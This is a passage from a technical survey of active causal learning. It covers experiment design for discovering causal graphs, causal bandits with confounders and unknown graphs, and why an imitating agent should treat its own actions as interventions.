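With 64 variables and a limit of 8 per experiment, the agent divides the variables into eight groups of eight. It randomises seven of the groups, one per experiment, which tests the direction of every edge between groups. It then tests the edges inside the groups, two groups at a time. Each of the four pairs needs three experiments, which adds 12. The total is 19 experiments, compared with 63 for one variable at a time and 7 with no limit.

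All these bounds also assume no feedback loops, an unbiased sample, and enough data for the agent to know every independence for certain. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that, with hidden confounders, N single-variable experiments would always be enough, as would 2 log₂(N) experiments that randomise many variables at once. They stressed that their bounds are "combinatorial rather than statistical", so the bounds don't show whether a few large experiments are better than many small ones.

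An agent that already knows the equivalence class can usually do better than the worst case. *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2012) proved a conjecture of Eberhardt's about how many experiments such an agent needs. The number depends on the largest group of variables in which every pair is joined by an edge of unknown direction. If this group has ω variables, log₂(ω) experiments, rounded up, are enough. In a chain of any length, ω is 2, so the agent needs only one experiment, in which it randomises every second variable to test the direction of every edge.

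### Updating on one result

In a noisy system, a single trial rarely establishes the direction of a causal arrow. Bayesian causal induction assigns a probability to each possible direction and updates it after every result. *Bayesian Causal Induction* (Ortega, 2011) illustrates this with a box that has a green light and a red light. Each light is on half the time, and the lights match three quarters of the time. An agent considers it equally likely that green causes red and that red causes green.

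If the agent merely sees both lights on, its probabilities don't change. Both hypotheses give this outcome a probability of 1/2 × 3/4. But suppose the agent switches on the green light itself and the red light comes on. If green causes red, this had a probability of 3/4. If red causes green, the switch has no effect on the red light, so the probability was 1/2. The new probability that green causes red is

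(3/4 × 1/2) / (3/4 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 3/5.

If the red light had stayed off, the probability would have fallen to 1/3.

Ortega then adds a second box with a green spinner and a red one. What the agent learns about this box from its intervention on the first depends on its prior assumptions. If it assumes that the same colour is the cause in both boxes, its probability that the green spinner drives the red one also rises to 3/5, even though it hasn't touched either spinner. If it considers all four combinations of causal directions equally likely, it learns nothing about the second box.

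### Choosing by expected information

An agent can use the same calculation before it acts, to predict how much it will learn. This requires a measure of uncertainty, the *entropy* of its probabilities over graphs:

H(G) = −Σ_g P(g) × log₂ P(g).

The unit is the *bit*, which is the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin. The *expected information gain* of an intervention a is the amount by which the agent expects its uncertainty to fall:

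gain(a) = H(G) − Σ_y P(y | a) × H(G | y, a),

where y ranges over the possible results. The agent then repeats five steps:

1. Start with a probability for each graph.
2. For each available intervention, use each graph to predict the results.
3. Work out how each result would change the probabilities, and average over the results to find the expected information gain.
4. Carry out the intervention with the highest expected gain.
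5. Update the probabilities using the actual result, and return to step 2.

Suppose an agent has narrowed the graph of A, B and C down to the two chains and the fork, and considers them equally likely. Its uncertainty is log₂(3), or 1.58 bits. There is no noise, so when the agent changes a variable it can see exactly which others respond:

| Intervention | A → B → C | A ← B ← C | A ← B → C | Expected gain |
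|---|---|---|---|---|
| On A | B and C respond | no response | no response | 0.92 bits |
| On B | C responds | A responds | A and C respond | 1.58 bits |
| On C | no response | A and B respond | no response | 0.92 bits |

An intervention on B removes all the uncertainty. An intervention on A identifies the graph with probability 1/3. Otherwise it leaves two equally likely graphs, which is one bit of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 1.58 − 2/3 × 1 = 0.92 bits. An agent that starts with A needs 1.67 experiments on average, while one that starts with B always needs one.

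Noise makes experiments much less informative. If the lights in Ortega's box matched perfectly, switching on the green one would usually favour the right answer, and finding the red light off would prove that green was not the cause. If the lights match only three quarters of the time, the expected gain from one intervention is only about 0.05 bits of information.

The value the agent chooses also matters. In the barometer example, the agent couldn't tell from the records whether the pressure drives the needle or the reverse. If it considers both equally likely, pushing the needle low once has an expected gain of about 0.19 bits, compared with only about 0.06 bits for pushing it high. The needle is usually high, so both hypotheses predict much the same pressure when the agent holds it there. Herlau (2022), in *Probability trees and the value of a single intervention*, found the same pattern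 with variables that have four values. Setting a variable to its most common value revealed little, and 20 observations were enough for the method to recommend a better value. In 100,000 random problems with eight values per variable, choosing interventions by expected gain produced about twice as much evidence for the true direction as choosing them at random.

An agent with a poor prior can choose a poor intervention. Suppose the agent wrongly rules out the fork and considers only the two chains. Intervening on A and intervening on B now each have an expected gain of one bit, so the agent may pick either. If the fork is the true graph and the agent intervenes on A, neither B nor C changes, and the agent becomes certain that the graph is A ← B ← C. If it intervenes on B, both A and C change, which neither chain allows, so the agent discovers that its list of graphs was incomplete. Expected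 information gain doesn't favour B because it measures only uncertainty among the graphs on the list.

Herlau's agent estimates probabilities from counts, and adds a small number to each count as a prior so that events it hasn't seen don't get a probability of zero. If that number is too small, one rare result can make the agent far too confident. Small samples can also make an intervention look more informative than it is.

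*Bayesian Active Learning for Bivariate Causal Discovery* raises another objection, that information gain may be a poor measure of how reliably an experiment identifies the causal direction. It treats finding the direction as a test between two hypotheses, and chooses interventions using the *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other.

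### Too many graphs to list

Tong and Koller developed this method for causal networks in *Active Learning for Structure in Bayesian Networks* (2001), as did Murphy in *Active Learning of Causal Bayes Net Structure* (2001). The main obstacle was the number of possible graphs. Three variables allow 25 graphs without cycles, five allow 29,281, and ten allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸.

Murphy therefore worked with a sample of graphs. His program moved between graphs by adding, removing or reversing a single arrow, and visited more probable graphs more often. It also sampled possible results, since n yes-or-no variables have 2ⁿ combinations of values. When the program updated its estimates, it ignored the values of any variables it had set itself, because those values were no evidence of how the variables normally behave.

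Tong and Koller sampled orderings of the variables, from causes to effects. Ten variables have only about 3.6 million orderings, and once the order is fixed, a program can consider each variable's parents separately. They measured the uncertainty about each edge and summed the results. Murphy thought the entropy over whole graphs was better justified, and he found it easier to put prior knowledge into graphs than into orderings. He conceded that Tong and Koller's method was faster.

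Murphy compared chosen interventions with random ones and with passive observation on three simulated networks. Chosen interventions found the structure fastest on the networks with 5 and 8 variables. On the 12-variable network, they did no better than random ones, and Murphy suspected that the program had not sampled for long enough. On the 8-variable network, the passive learner was at first slightly better at predicting further observations, even though it had the wrong structure. It was worse at predicting the effects of interventions, especially those that set several variables at once.

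*Bayesian optimal experimental design for inferring causal structure* (2021) reduces another part of the computation needed to choose an experiment. Its method estimates the gain from each possible experiment using simple summaries of the current probabilities, rather than updating those probabilities on many simulated data sets. The method performed well against competing methods in simulations and was also applied to real data from a network of signalling proteins.

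### Planning with a budget

Laboratories often run several experiments in parallel before they see any results. *ABCD-Strategy* (Agrawal, Squires and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for choosing experiments when the number of rounds and samples is fixed. In each round, the method builds a list by repeatedly adding the experiment that most increases the expected gain of the whole list. It can repeat an intervention if more samples of it would be more useful than trying a new one.

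The experimenter can also set a narrower goal than learning the whole graph. For example, a biologist may want to know only which genes are downstream of a particular gene, and the method then measures uncertainty about that question alone.

A chain of variables illustrates the method when each round allows only one intervention. In a 15-variable chain with no colliders, any variable could be the source, from which all arrows point away. The agent does best to start by intervening on the middle variable. If only the variables to its right respond, the source is on the left, and the agent next tries the middle of the left half. Without noise, three rounds are enough. In simulations on fifty 11-variable chains, the method greatly reduced uncertainty in every run, while a typical run of random interventions barely reduced it. Even when the agent had to choose all the interventions in advance,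 a typical run of the method did as well as the best random runs.

The method identified most of the random graphs with complete certainty from 192 samples taken in three rounds. Its advantage was less consistent on a simulated network of ten genes, where it had 16 observational samples and two samples for each intervention. There it beat random choice at finding the genes downstream of several central genes, but results varied widely.

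Agrawal and colleagues proved that, when the goal is to learn the whole graph, choosing a round's interventions one at a time achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible score for that round. The score is itself an approximation, and the guarantee doesn't extend to a series of rounds. *Sample Efficient Active Learning of Causal Trees* shows that on tree-shaped graphs, always choosing the intervention with the highest immediate information gain can require exponentially more interventions than a better plan.

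### Learning how to experiment

*Learning Neural Causal Models with Active Interventions* (2021) used a fixed rule to choose interventions and neural networks to learn the graph. The rule beat random choice by more on larger graphs, but it still used more interventions than necessary. A program can instead learn its strategy from practice. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) trained a policy to plan a sequence of experiments. With ten experiments on simulated 20-gene networks based on the bacterium *E. coli*, the policy beat random choice, a method that looked only one step ahead, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

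In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) used a small language model to choose experiments. ACE is given the causal graph and has to learn the equations, so it solves a different problem from the methods above. At each step, the language model receives a description of the graph, the current prediction error for each variable and the latest interventions, then proposes four new interventions, such as do(X₂ = 1.3). The program tries each proposal on the simulated system, trains a copy of its causal model on the results, and scores the proposal mainly by how much the error falls. The program then carries out the best proposal and updates the causal model.

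The language model then learns from the best and worst of the four proposals through direct preference optimisation, which makes it more likely to produce the better one. Cooper and Velasquez chose this method because the improvement from a typical experiment shrank about 500-fold as the causal model got better. A method that learns to predict the size of its rewards has trouble when they shrink that much, but the ranking of the proposals, which direct preference optimisation relies on, stayed fairly stable.

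Their main test had five variables. X₂ was almost exactly 2X₁ + 1, and both affected X₃. The results below show the median total error after an average of 171 rounds:

| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| ACE | 0.61 |
| Expected information gain | 1.99 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.06 |
| Each variable in turn | 2.09 |
| Random | 2.21 |

ACE made 99.8 percent of its interventions on X₁ and X₂. This makes sense because the two normally move together, which makes their effects on X₃ very hard to separate by observation alone. Intervening on X₂ breaks the connection. In a system of three coupled oscillators, ACE also intervened mostly on the middle one, whose movements made the outer two look directly connected. Its error in estimating the couplings was 0.042, compared with 0.245 for random interventions.

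On a system with 30 variables, the lowest error that ACE reached averaged 1.95 over three runs, while random choice never got much below 5.80. By the end, ACE's error had risen to an average of 4.13 and varied greatly between runs, compared with 5.85 for random choice. The method based on expected information gain took too long to run at this size.

These comparisons count only the interventions that ACE selected, but ACE tried four candidates at every step to find the best one. The competing method based on expected information gain instead used its own models to predict the results of its candidates. Cooper and Velasquez point out that ACE needs the trials only during training, and that extra experiments would not have helped the simpler methods because they had stopped improving. But the reported errors come from the training runs, and in a real laboratory each trial would be another experiment.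 The evidence that ACE saves experiments is therefore weaker than the evidence that it learns a sensible strategy.

### When careful choice makes little difference

*Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026) separates the benefit of intervening from the benefit of choosing which variable to intervene on next. In one simulated task, interventions recovered the true graph with 1,800 records, while the same number of extra observations left six edges without a direction. But a strategy that targeted gaps in the data needed as many records as one that intervened on each variable in turn. The order of interventions hardly matters if an agent will have to intervene on nearly every variable.

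Noise can also reduce the benefit of choosing interventions well. A strategy that starts from the equivalence class assumes that the agent has the right class and can interpret each result correctly, and small samples make both less likely. Hauser and Bühlmann found smaller errors when they used the interventional data to help estimate the class as well, instead of only to determine the edge directions that observational data had left open.

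Biologists can now change the activity of many genes and measure the effects in individual cells, but they can't always be sure which genes a treatment acts on directly, and there may be thousands of variables. *Amortized Bayesian Causal Discovery of Extended Factor Graphs* (Gu, 2026) presents a method that estimates probabilities over graphs even when the targets are unknown. It identified both known and new gene targets of growth factors in data from real single-cell experiments. The method's most probable graph is guaranteed to be right only up to an equivalence class, so further experiments may still be needed to settle some arrows.

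Gu's method interprets experiments that biologists have already done. Its probabilities could also be the starting point for choosing the next experiment, but a biologist who wants to move a cell into a particular state may not need to learn the whole graph. *A more effective experimental design for engineering a cell* recommends learning only enough about the causal mechanisms to find the best intervention.

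## Learning causes while acting for reward

A biologist looking for the best way to change a cell can experiment first and apply the answer later, but many agents never get a separate period for experiments. When a hospital tries a treatment on its patients, or a shop tries a price on its customers, the result of each trial counts toward the reward.

The simplest model of this situation is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. Each available action is an *arm*. In each of T rounds, the agent picks an arm and gets a random reward, without knowing the arms' average rewards. Its *regret* is how much less it earns than the best possible policy would:

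regret = T × (average reward of the best arm) − (sum of the average rewards of the arms it picked).

If an arm's average reward is 0.1 below the best arm's, each pick of that arm adds 0.1 to the regret. The agent has to try arms it knows little about, but it should soon stop picking the bad ones. The *upper confidence bound* method estimates the highest plausible average reward for each arm, given how often the agent has tried it, and picks the arm with the highest estimate. *Thompson sampling* randomly draws a plausible average reward for each arm and picks the arm with the highest draw.

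Neither method uses a causal graph. In the earlier hospital example, a bandit learner that assigned the treatment itself would find the correct recovery rates, even without knowing how ill each patient was. Its choices depend only on past results and its own random numbers, and neither affects how ill the next patient is. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, make this argument in general. An agent has access to the causes of its own actions, so no hidden factor can influence both what it tries and what it earns. If the evidence e includes every parent of the action, then

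P(y | do(a), e) = P(y | a, e).

A causal graph can still help because it shows how the arms are related. Actions that affect the same causal system often have related results, but an ordinary bandit learner treats each arm as a separate unknown.

### What one trial shows about other actions

*Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) uses the example of a farmer whose crop depends on temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture, each of which can be high or low. Every season, the farmer can set one of them high or low, or leave the field alone, which makes seven actions. The weather determines whatever the farmer doesn't set, and the three variables are independent of one another.

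There are therefore no back-door paths, so a high temperature predicts the same harvest whether the farmer observes it or sets it. If the farmer leaves the field alone and the season is hot, dry and rich in the nutrient, the harvest is evidence about three other actions: heating the field, keeping it dry and adding the nutrient. An ordinary bandit learner would count it only as evidence about leaving the field alone.

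This doesn't work for conditions that rarely occur. If the soil is almost never wet, the farmer has to irrigate to find out what irrigation does. For N independent yes-or-no causes, Lattimore and colleagues' algorithm takes four steps:

1. Leave the system alone for half the rounds and record everything.
2. Estimate the reward for each setting from the rounds in which it occurred naturally.
3. Divide the other half of the rounds equally among the settings that were too rare.
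4. Recommend the setting with the highest estimated reward.

Suppose there are 50 variables and 1,000 rounds. Forty-eight of the variables behave like fair coins, and the other two are always 0 unless someone sets them to 1. In the first 500 rounds, the agent sees each value of the 48 variables about 250 times. It then spends 250 rounds on each of the two settings it has never seen. A learner that divided its rounds equally among all 101 actions would try each about 10 times.

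Lattimore and colleagues measure *simple regret*, the gap between the best action's average reward and that of the action the agent finally recommends. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantees are

with the graph: √(m/T)

without the graph: √(N/T).

Here m measures how many variables have rare values. It is the smallest whole number τ of at least 2 such that at most τ variables have a value with probability below 1/τ. In the example, m is 2 and N is 50, so an ordinary learner needs roughly 25 times as many rounds for the same guarantee. No strategy can improve on √(m/T) by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

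In simulations, the advantage disappeared as m approached N. The algorithm does not use rewards to choose what to try, so it keeps testing rare settings that have already done badly, while the ordinary learner concentrates on promising ones.

In other graphs, an agent may learn very little by only observing. Suppose each variable in a chain copies the one before it, and the first is always 0 unless the agent changes it. An agent that only observes never sees what happens when any of the variables is 1, but it can see this for all of them at once by setting the first to 1. For such cases, Lattimore and colleagues have a second algorithm that uses every trial to estimate the reward of every action. A trial's reward counts double in the estimate for action a if the values of the reward's parents in that trial are twice as likely under a as under the mixture of actions the agent is using. To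 calculate these weights, however, the agent must already know how each action affects the reward's parents.

### When to leave a variable alone

An agent that can set several variables can sometimes earn more by setting only some of them. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end of the stairs and is on when exactly one switch is up. The top switch is up or down at random, and the agent can't see it. A helper can see it, and moves the bottom switch to turn the lamp on or off as requested. The agent earns 1 whenever the lamp is on.

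With 1 for "up" or "on" and 0 for "down" or "off", the equations are

bottom switch = request ⊕ top switch

lamp = bottom switch ⊕ top switch,

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. A coin toss determines the request unless the agent sets it.

| What the agent sets | Best average reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| The request | 1 |
| The bottom switch | 0.5 |
| The request and the bottom switch | 0.5 |

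*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives these equations without the lamp. When the agent takes over the bottom switch, the helper can no longer adjust it to a factor that the agent can't see. If the helper always kept the lamp on without being asked, the agent would do best to set nothing.

*Structural Causal Bandits* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) shows how to use a graph to find the sets of variables worth setting. In the lamp example, the agent has nine actions: one that sets nothing, two requests, two switch positions and four combinations of a request and a switch position. Once the agent sets the bottom switch, the request makes no difference to the lamp, so the four combinations are redundant. Setting nothing gives a mixture of the results of the two requests, so it can't beat the better request. That leaves the two requests and the two switch positions. The graph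 alone can't rule out the switch positions, because setting the bottom switch could be best if the helper is careless and the top switch hardly ever moves.

For larger graphs, the method considers only variables that can affect the reward. It starts a group with the reward, adds any variable that shares a hidden cause with a member, then adds everything downstream, and repeats until the group stops growing. The group's *border* is the set of parents of its members that lie outside it. For the lamp, the group contains the lamp and the bottom switch, and the border is the request. Cutting the arrows into the bottom switch, including the hidden influence on it, leaves only the lamp in the group and makes the switch the border. A set of variables is worth exploring exactly when cutting the arrows into it makes it the border. If no hidden cause links the reward to any of its ancestors, the only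 set worth exploring is the reward's parents.

Lee and Bareinboim tested the method in simulations. One had the same graph as the lamp, and another had five variables that the agent could set. The results below are for Thompson sampling:

| Actions considered | Lamp graph: actions | Regret after 1,000 rounds | Larger graph: actions | Regret after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those worth exploring | 4 | 16 | 16 | 91 |
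| Every combination | 9 | 43 | 243 | 1,469 |
| All variables at once | 4 | 272 | 32 | 2,785 |

The learner that always set every variable never found the best action, because that action wasn't among its options. The learner that considered every combination also wasn't given the graph, but by the end it was choosing the best action 93 percent of the time in the problem with the smaller graph and 85 percent in the one with the larger graph. The graph therefore saved time but wasn't needed to find the best action.

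In many systems, the agent can't set some of the variables. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) proves a limit on the average regret of a form of Thompson sampling in such systems. The limit depends partly on the agent's initial uncertainty about which action is best, whereas the information gain in the previous section was mostly about the graph.

### The casino

Sometimes the agent's own inclination contains useful information. In an example from Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, a casino has discovered that its customers' choice between two slot machines depends on whether they are drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. The customers don't know this. The casino installs machines that detect both and adjust their payouts:

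| Situation | Machine 1 pays out | Machine 2 pays out | Player is inclined to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, no blinking | 10% | 50% | Machine 1 |
| Sober, blinking | 50% | 10% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, no blinking | 40% | 20% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, blinking | 20% | 40% | Machine 1 |

All four situations are equally common. Players who follow their inclination win 10 percent of the time when sober and 20 percent when drunk, or 15 percent overall. The law requires machines to pay out at least 30 percent of the time, so inspectors run a randomised trial in which a coin toss decides which machine each player uses. Both machines pay out exactly 30 percent of the time.

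Like the inspectors, an ordinary bandit learner correctly estimates that P(win | do(machine 1)) and P(win | do(machine 2)) are both 0.30, so it has no reason to prefer either machine. But a player who always goes against their inclination wins 50 percent of the time when sober and 40 percent when drunk, or 45 percent overall.

Someone could work this out without knowing about the alcohol or the lights. Half the players are inclined towards each machine. If q is the chance of winning for players who go against their inclination, the trial's result must be

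0.30 = ½ × 0.15 + ½ × q,

so q = 0.45. With more than two machines, this calculation is no longer enough, but the agent can notice its inclination, pause, and then choose at random. Over many rounds, it learns how each machine pays for each inclination.

Bareinboim and colleagues describe this as counterfactual reasoning, because the player asks what would happen if they played machine 2 when they were about to choose machine 1. The player can test this by playing machine 2, because the inclination comes before the action. Nobody could test the alternative in the earlier patient example, because the outcome had already occurred.

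The problem with plain do(X = x) in the casino is that it averages over all inclinations. Nothing is wrong with the estimate of 0.30, but it answers a less useful question than

P(win | do(machine), inclination).

The simulations support this reading. Over 1,000 plays, ordinary Thompson sampling had an average regret of 150. A version that treated the inclination as one more observed variable had a regret of 11. Bareinboim and colleagues' method, which also used records of how often players won when they followed their inclination, had a regret of about 1. Most of the improvement therefore came from recording the inclination, although they warn that not every observed variable is safe to use this way.

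In a second casino, machine 1 won more often in the records, 40 percent of the time compared with 15 percent for machine 2. In the randomised trial, machine 2 won slightly more often, 37.5 percent of the time compared with 35 percent for machine 1. Going against one's inclination was again the best strategy, and it won 45 percent of the time.

An artificial agent that chooses with its own random numbers has no such inclination, so the method is more relevant to a system that advises people. For example, a doctor's first choice of drug may reflect something about the patient that isn't in the notes, so the system should ask for that choice before recommending anything. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) develops this into a general theory of policies that take the intended action into account.

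### When the graph is unknown

Learning a causal graph first and then using it to earn rewards doesn't always help an agent. According to *Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph Structure* (2021), if effects can be arbitrarily weak, an agent that sets one variable at a time can't guarantee a better rate of regret than an ordinary bandit learner.

Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2025), in *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits*, proved that learning the reward's parents can conflict with earning rewards. Suppose there are ten variables, all 0 unless something sets them to 1, and the agent can set two at a time. Setting A and B to 1 also sets the other eight to 1 and earns a reward of 1. Any other action earns nothing. An agent that keeps setting A and B can't tell whether the reward depends directly on them or on two of the other eight, because all ten are always 1. To find out,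 it would have to try other pairs and give up the reward.

The example is deliberately extreme. If the other variables sometimes varied by chance, the agent could learn which ones matter while still collecting reward, and the conflict would be weaker.

Shahverdikondori and colleagues also found an algorithm that earns nearly as much as possible without learning the graph. Suppose an agent can set 20 yes-or-no variables, three of which affect the reward directly. There are about a million combinations, but one in eight gives those three variables their best values. If there are 10,000 rounds, the algorithm picks 37 combinations at random at the start and runs an ordinary bandit method on them. The chance that all 37 miss the best values is less than 1 percent. Apart from logarithmic factors, the algorithm's worst-case regret grows at the same rate as that of an agent told which three variables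 matter. The algorithm must be given the number of variables that directly affect the reward. A second version works without that number but has higher regret in some cases.

This works only if there are no hidden confounders. With the staircase lamp, every combination that sets both variables earns 0.5, so a random selection of those combinations would never include the best action.

In experiments with eight variables, one of which directly affected the reward, Shahverdikondori and colleagues' algorithms had about a twentieth of the regret of two competitors. One competitor first looked for the reward's parents, and the other was an ordinary bandit learner that chose among all the actions. But the tested versions of Shahverdikondori and colleagues' algorithms also used each round's result as evidence about any other action whose settings happened to occur in that round. This treats observing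 a variable's value as equivalent to setting it, which they acknowledge could cause high regret in some systems. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from choosing a random subset.

Stronger assumptions about the system can make causal knowledge more useful. In *Causal Bandit Over Unknown Graphs*, Zhao and Zhou (2025) first studied systems with normally distributed variables. Their method uses back-door adjustment to combine observational and experimental data while the graph is still uncertain. They proved better regret rates than standard bandit methods, with much less dependence on the number of actions, and extended the results to systems with hidden confounders.

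An agent may also know the Markov equivalence class from its records. Park and Lee give an algorithm that allows for hidden causes and finds every set of variables that could be the best to intervene on in at least one graph in the class. The agent can then explore those sets without first identifying the true graph. Their paper also corrects their earlier work, including a 2025 theorem to which they found a counterexample.

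### Using records that may mislead

Records from other agents can reduce how much an agent needs to explore, even when hidden factors influenced those agents' choices. In the hospital's records, 500 of 1,000 patients received the treatment and 250 of those recovered. If the hospital had treated everyone, those 250 would still have recovered, along with anywhere from none to all of the other 500 patients, so the recovery rate with treatment must be between 25 and 75 percent. Similarly, 350 untreated patients recovered, so the rate without treatment must be between 35 and 85 percent.

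These ranges are wide, but an agent that finds another treatment with an 80 percent recovery rate can rule out the first one without trying it. Lee and Bareinboim report that Zhang and Bareinboim used such bounds in 2017 to speed up bandit learning. Park and Lee derive bounds from data collected in other environments and prove a limit on regret that holds if the bounds are correct.

*Reinforcement learning* extends the bandit problem to sequences of choices, in which each action can change the agent's next situation. A common approach is to learn a model of these changes from records and use it to plan. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) point out in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* that standard methods learn the wrong model if a hidden factor influenced the recorded actions, and that more records of the same kind don't correct it. Their solution uses *proxies*, observed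 variables that carry information about the hidden factor.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports small tests of a similar approach. In one scenario, doctors choose doses partly according to a patient's sensitivity, which the records omit. A causal policy that used a proxy for sensitivity did better than a standard policy that ignored it, and its advantage grew as the confounding got stronger. This comparison favours the causal policy, and a standard policy that also had the proxy would have been a better test of whether causal reasoning helped.

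### Can trial and error do without causal models?

*Model-free* reinforcement learning estimates how much reward actions bring in different situations, without modelling how the world produces that reward. Programs have learned to play video games well this way, which may suggest that an agent doesn't need a causal graph to earn rewards.

Schulte and Poupart largely agree for an agent that learns from its own experience, because its ordinary estimates are already estimates of causal effects. Their argument also covers some cases of learning from others, such as the first stage of training AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, on records of expert games. Go has no hidden information, so the program could see everything on the board that the experts had seen.

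A model-free learner can solve the lamp problem if "set only the request" is on its list of actions, and the casino problem if its inclination is among its observations, so neither example refutes this view. But someone has to include that action and that observation, and the reason to include them comes from the causal analysis. Trying every combination also takes much longer when there are many variables, as in Lee and Bareinboim's larger simulation. That matters little in a video game, where trials are quick, but it matters more to a farmer, who gets only one trial a season.

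Schulte and Poupart identify one kind of question that needs a causal model even when an agent learns from its own actions. A hockey player who passed the puck can use past experience to estimate the chance of scoring with a shot in the same situation. But if the player shot and missed, whether a pass would have led to a goal is a counterfactual question, like the earlier one about the untreated patient, and past experience alone can't answer it.

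Causal models should help most when an agent learns from someone else's experience and can't see everything that person saw. For example, a player who feels an injury may shoot less and also score less. The player can take the injury into account, but a coach who doesn't know about it may give shooting too much credit for the goals.

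## How an agent should learn from its own and others' actions

Many programs learn by imitation, predicting what an expert would do next and then doing it. Such a program may not see everything that influenced the expert, so even if it predicts the expert's actions perfectly, it can be wrong about the results of its own.

### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where it is and always opens the right one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

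The model predicts the expert very well. Before the expert chooses, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with probability 1, and it is always right.

Now the model has to choose a box with no information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it would the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. It would have done the same for box 2 if it had picked that box. Ortega and colleagues call this error a *self-delusion*.

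Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box that someone opens and o what is inside. If the model treats the choice as an observation, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) × P(a | θ′) × P(o | θ′, a).

If it treats the choice as an intervention, the result is

P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) × P(o | θ, a) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) × P(o | θ′, a).

The dropped term, P(a | θ), is the probability that the expert would open box a if the prize were in box θ. The expert's choice is evidence because, unlike the model's random pick, it depended on where the prize was.

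Before anyone looks inside, there is no o, so the last factor drops out of both formulas. For box 1, the first gives

(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1,

and the second gives ½ / (½ + ½) = ½. The model should therefore expect a prize with probability 1/2.

If box 1 turns out to contain the frog, the first formula gives 0/0, because the model assigned this outcome zero probability. The second formula correctly puts the prize in box 2. An agent can therefore learn from the results of its action, but not from the choice itself.

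What an agent should learn from its own action depends on the causal graph. If someone waits for the agent to choose and then hides the prize in that box, the arrow runs from the choice to the prize's location, so do(box 1) puts the prize in box 1. In the casino, the player's inclination was useful evidence because drink and the blinking lights had influenced it.

The problem disappears if the model observes everything that the expert's choices depended on. When θ is observed, the model's own choice provides no further evidence about θ, so the two formulas agree. This is why a program can safely learn Go from expert games. The error is also small when observations soon reveal what the expert knew, because they outweigh any false evidence from the agent's own actions.

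### Many choices in a row

In a longer task, the agent should condition on everything it has observed and treat all of its own past actions as interventions. Its probabilities for the next action are then

P(a_{t+1} | do(a_1, …, a_t), o_1, …, o_t) = Σ_θ P(a_{t+1} | θ, a_1, …, a_t, o_1, …, o_t) × P(θ | do(a_1, …, a_t), o_1, …, o_t).

This formula averages what the expert would do for each possible θ, weighted by how probable that θ now is. The agent can get the same result without computing the sum:

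1. Draw one θ at random, using its current probabilities.
2. Choose an action as the expert would if that θ were true.
3. Observe the result and update the probabilities of θ, leaving out the term for its own choice.
4. Return to step 1.

This is Thompson sampling, which the previous section described as a practical way to play a bandit. Ortega and colleagues derive it from the aim of imitating an expert who knows more than the agent.

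They tested the rule on a bandit with five arms. The best arm pays 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert knows which arm is best, and picks it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. Suppose an agent that considers all the arms equally promising picks arm 3. The probability it should then give to arm 3 being the best is very different under the two rules:

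| What the agent has seen | Own pick counted as evidence | Own pick treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own pick | 60% | 20% |
| Arm 3 paid | 82% | 43% |
| Arm 3 did not pay | 33% | 8% |

An agent that counts its own pick as evidence starts out 20 percent confident in arm 3 and becomes more confident after picking it and losing. It is then likely to pick the arm again and count that pick as further evidence.

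Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each rule. Among the agents that counted their picks as evidence, one settled on the best arm and the other two mostly stayed with a bad one. All three agents that treated their picks as interventions tried several arms and then settled on the best. In the last five rounds, these three agents chose the best arm 14 times out of 15, while the three that counted their picks as evidence chose it 5 times out of 15. Six runs are only an illustration, but the table shows why the first rule goes wrong.

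### Training on the agent's own choices

Most programs don't store θ or apply Bayes' rule explicitly. They are networks that learn to predict the next item in a sequence, so the difference between seeing and doing has to come from their training. Ortega and colleagues propose a method that needs an expert who is present and knows θ:

1. The agent gives a probability for each action the expert might take, and picks its own action using those probabilities.
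2. The expert reveals what they would have done. The agent's penalty is larger the less probable it considered that action.
3. The training program discards the expert's action, and the task continues from the agent's.
4. The agent predicts the result, and its penalty depends on how probable it considered what actually happened.

The penalty in step 2 is a *counterfactual* teaching signal, because it concerns an action that the expert would have taken but didn't. The penalty in step 4 is a *factual* one. With the two boxes, the agent finds a frog half the time, so it learns to predict a prize with probability 1/2. If it gets a second try, it also learns from the expert's answers to switch boxes after finding a frog.

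The method works because the agent's choices during training don't depend on where the prize is. This makes it hard to replace training with recordings of an expert. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the agent picks box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The program could switch to a recording that starts with box 2, but the prize may have been in a different place in that recording. A larger collection of recordings has the same problem. Ortega and colleagues left imitation from recordings alone as an open problem and said it needs assumptions about what the expert might have known.

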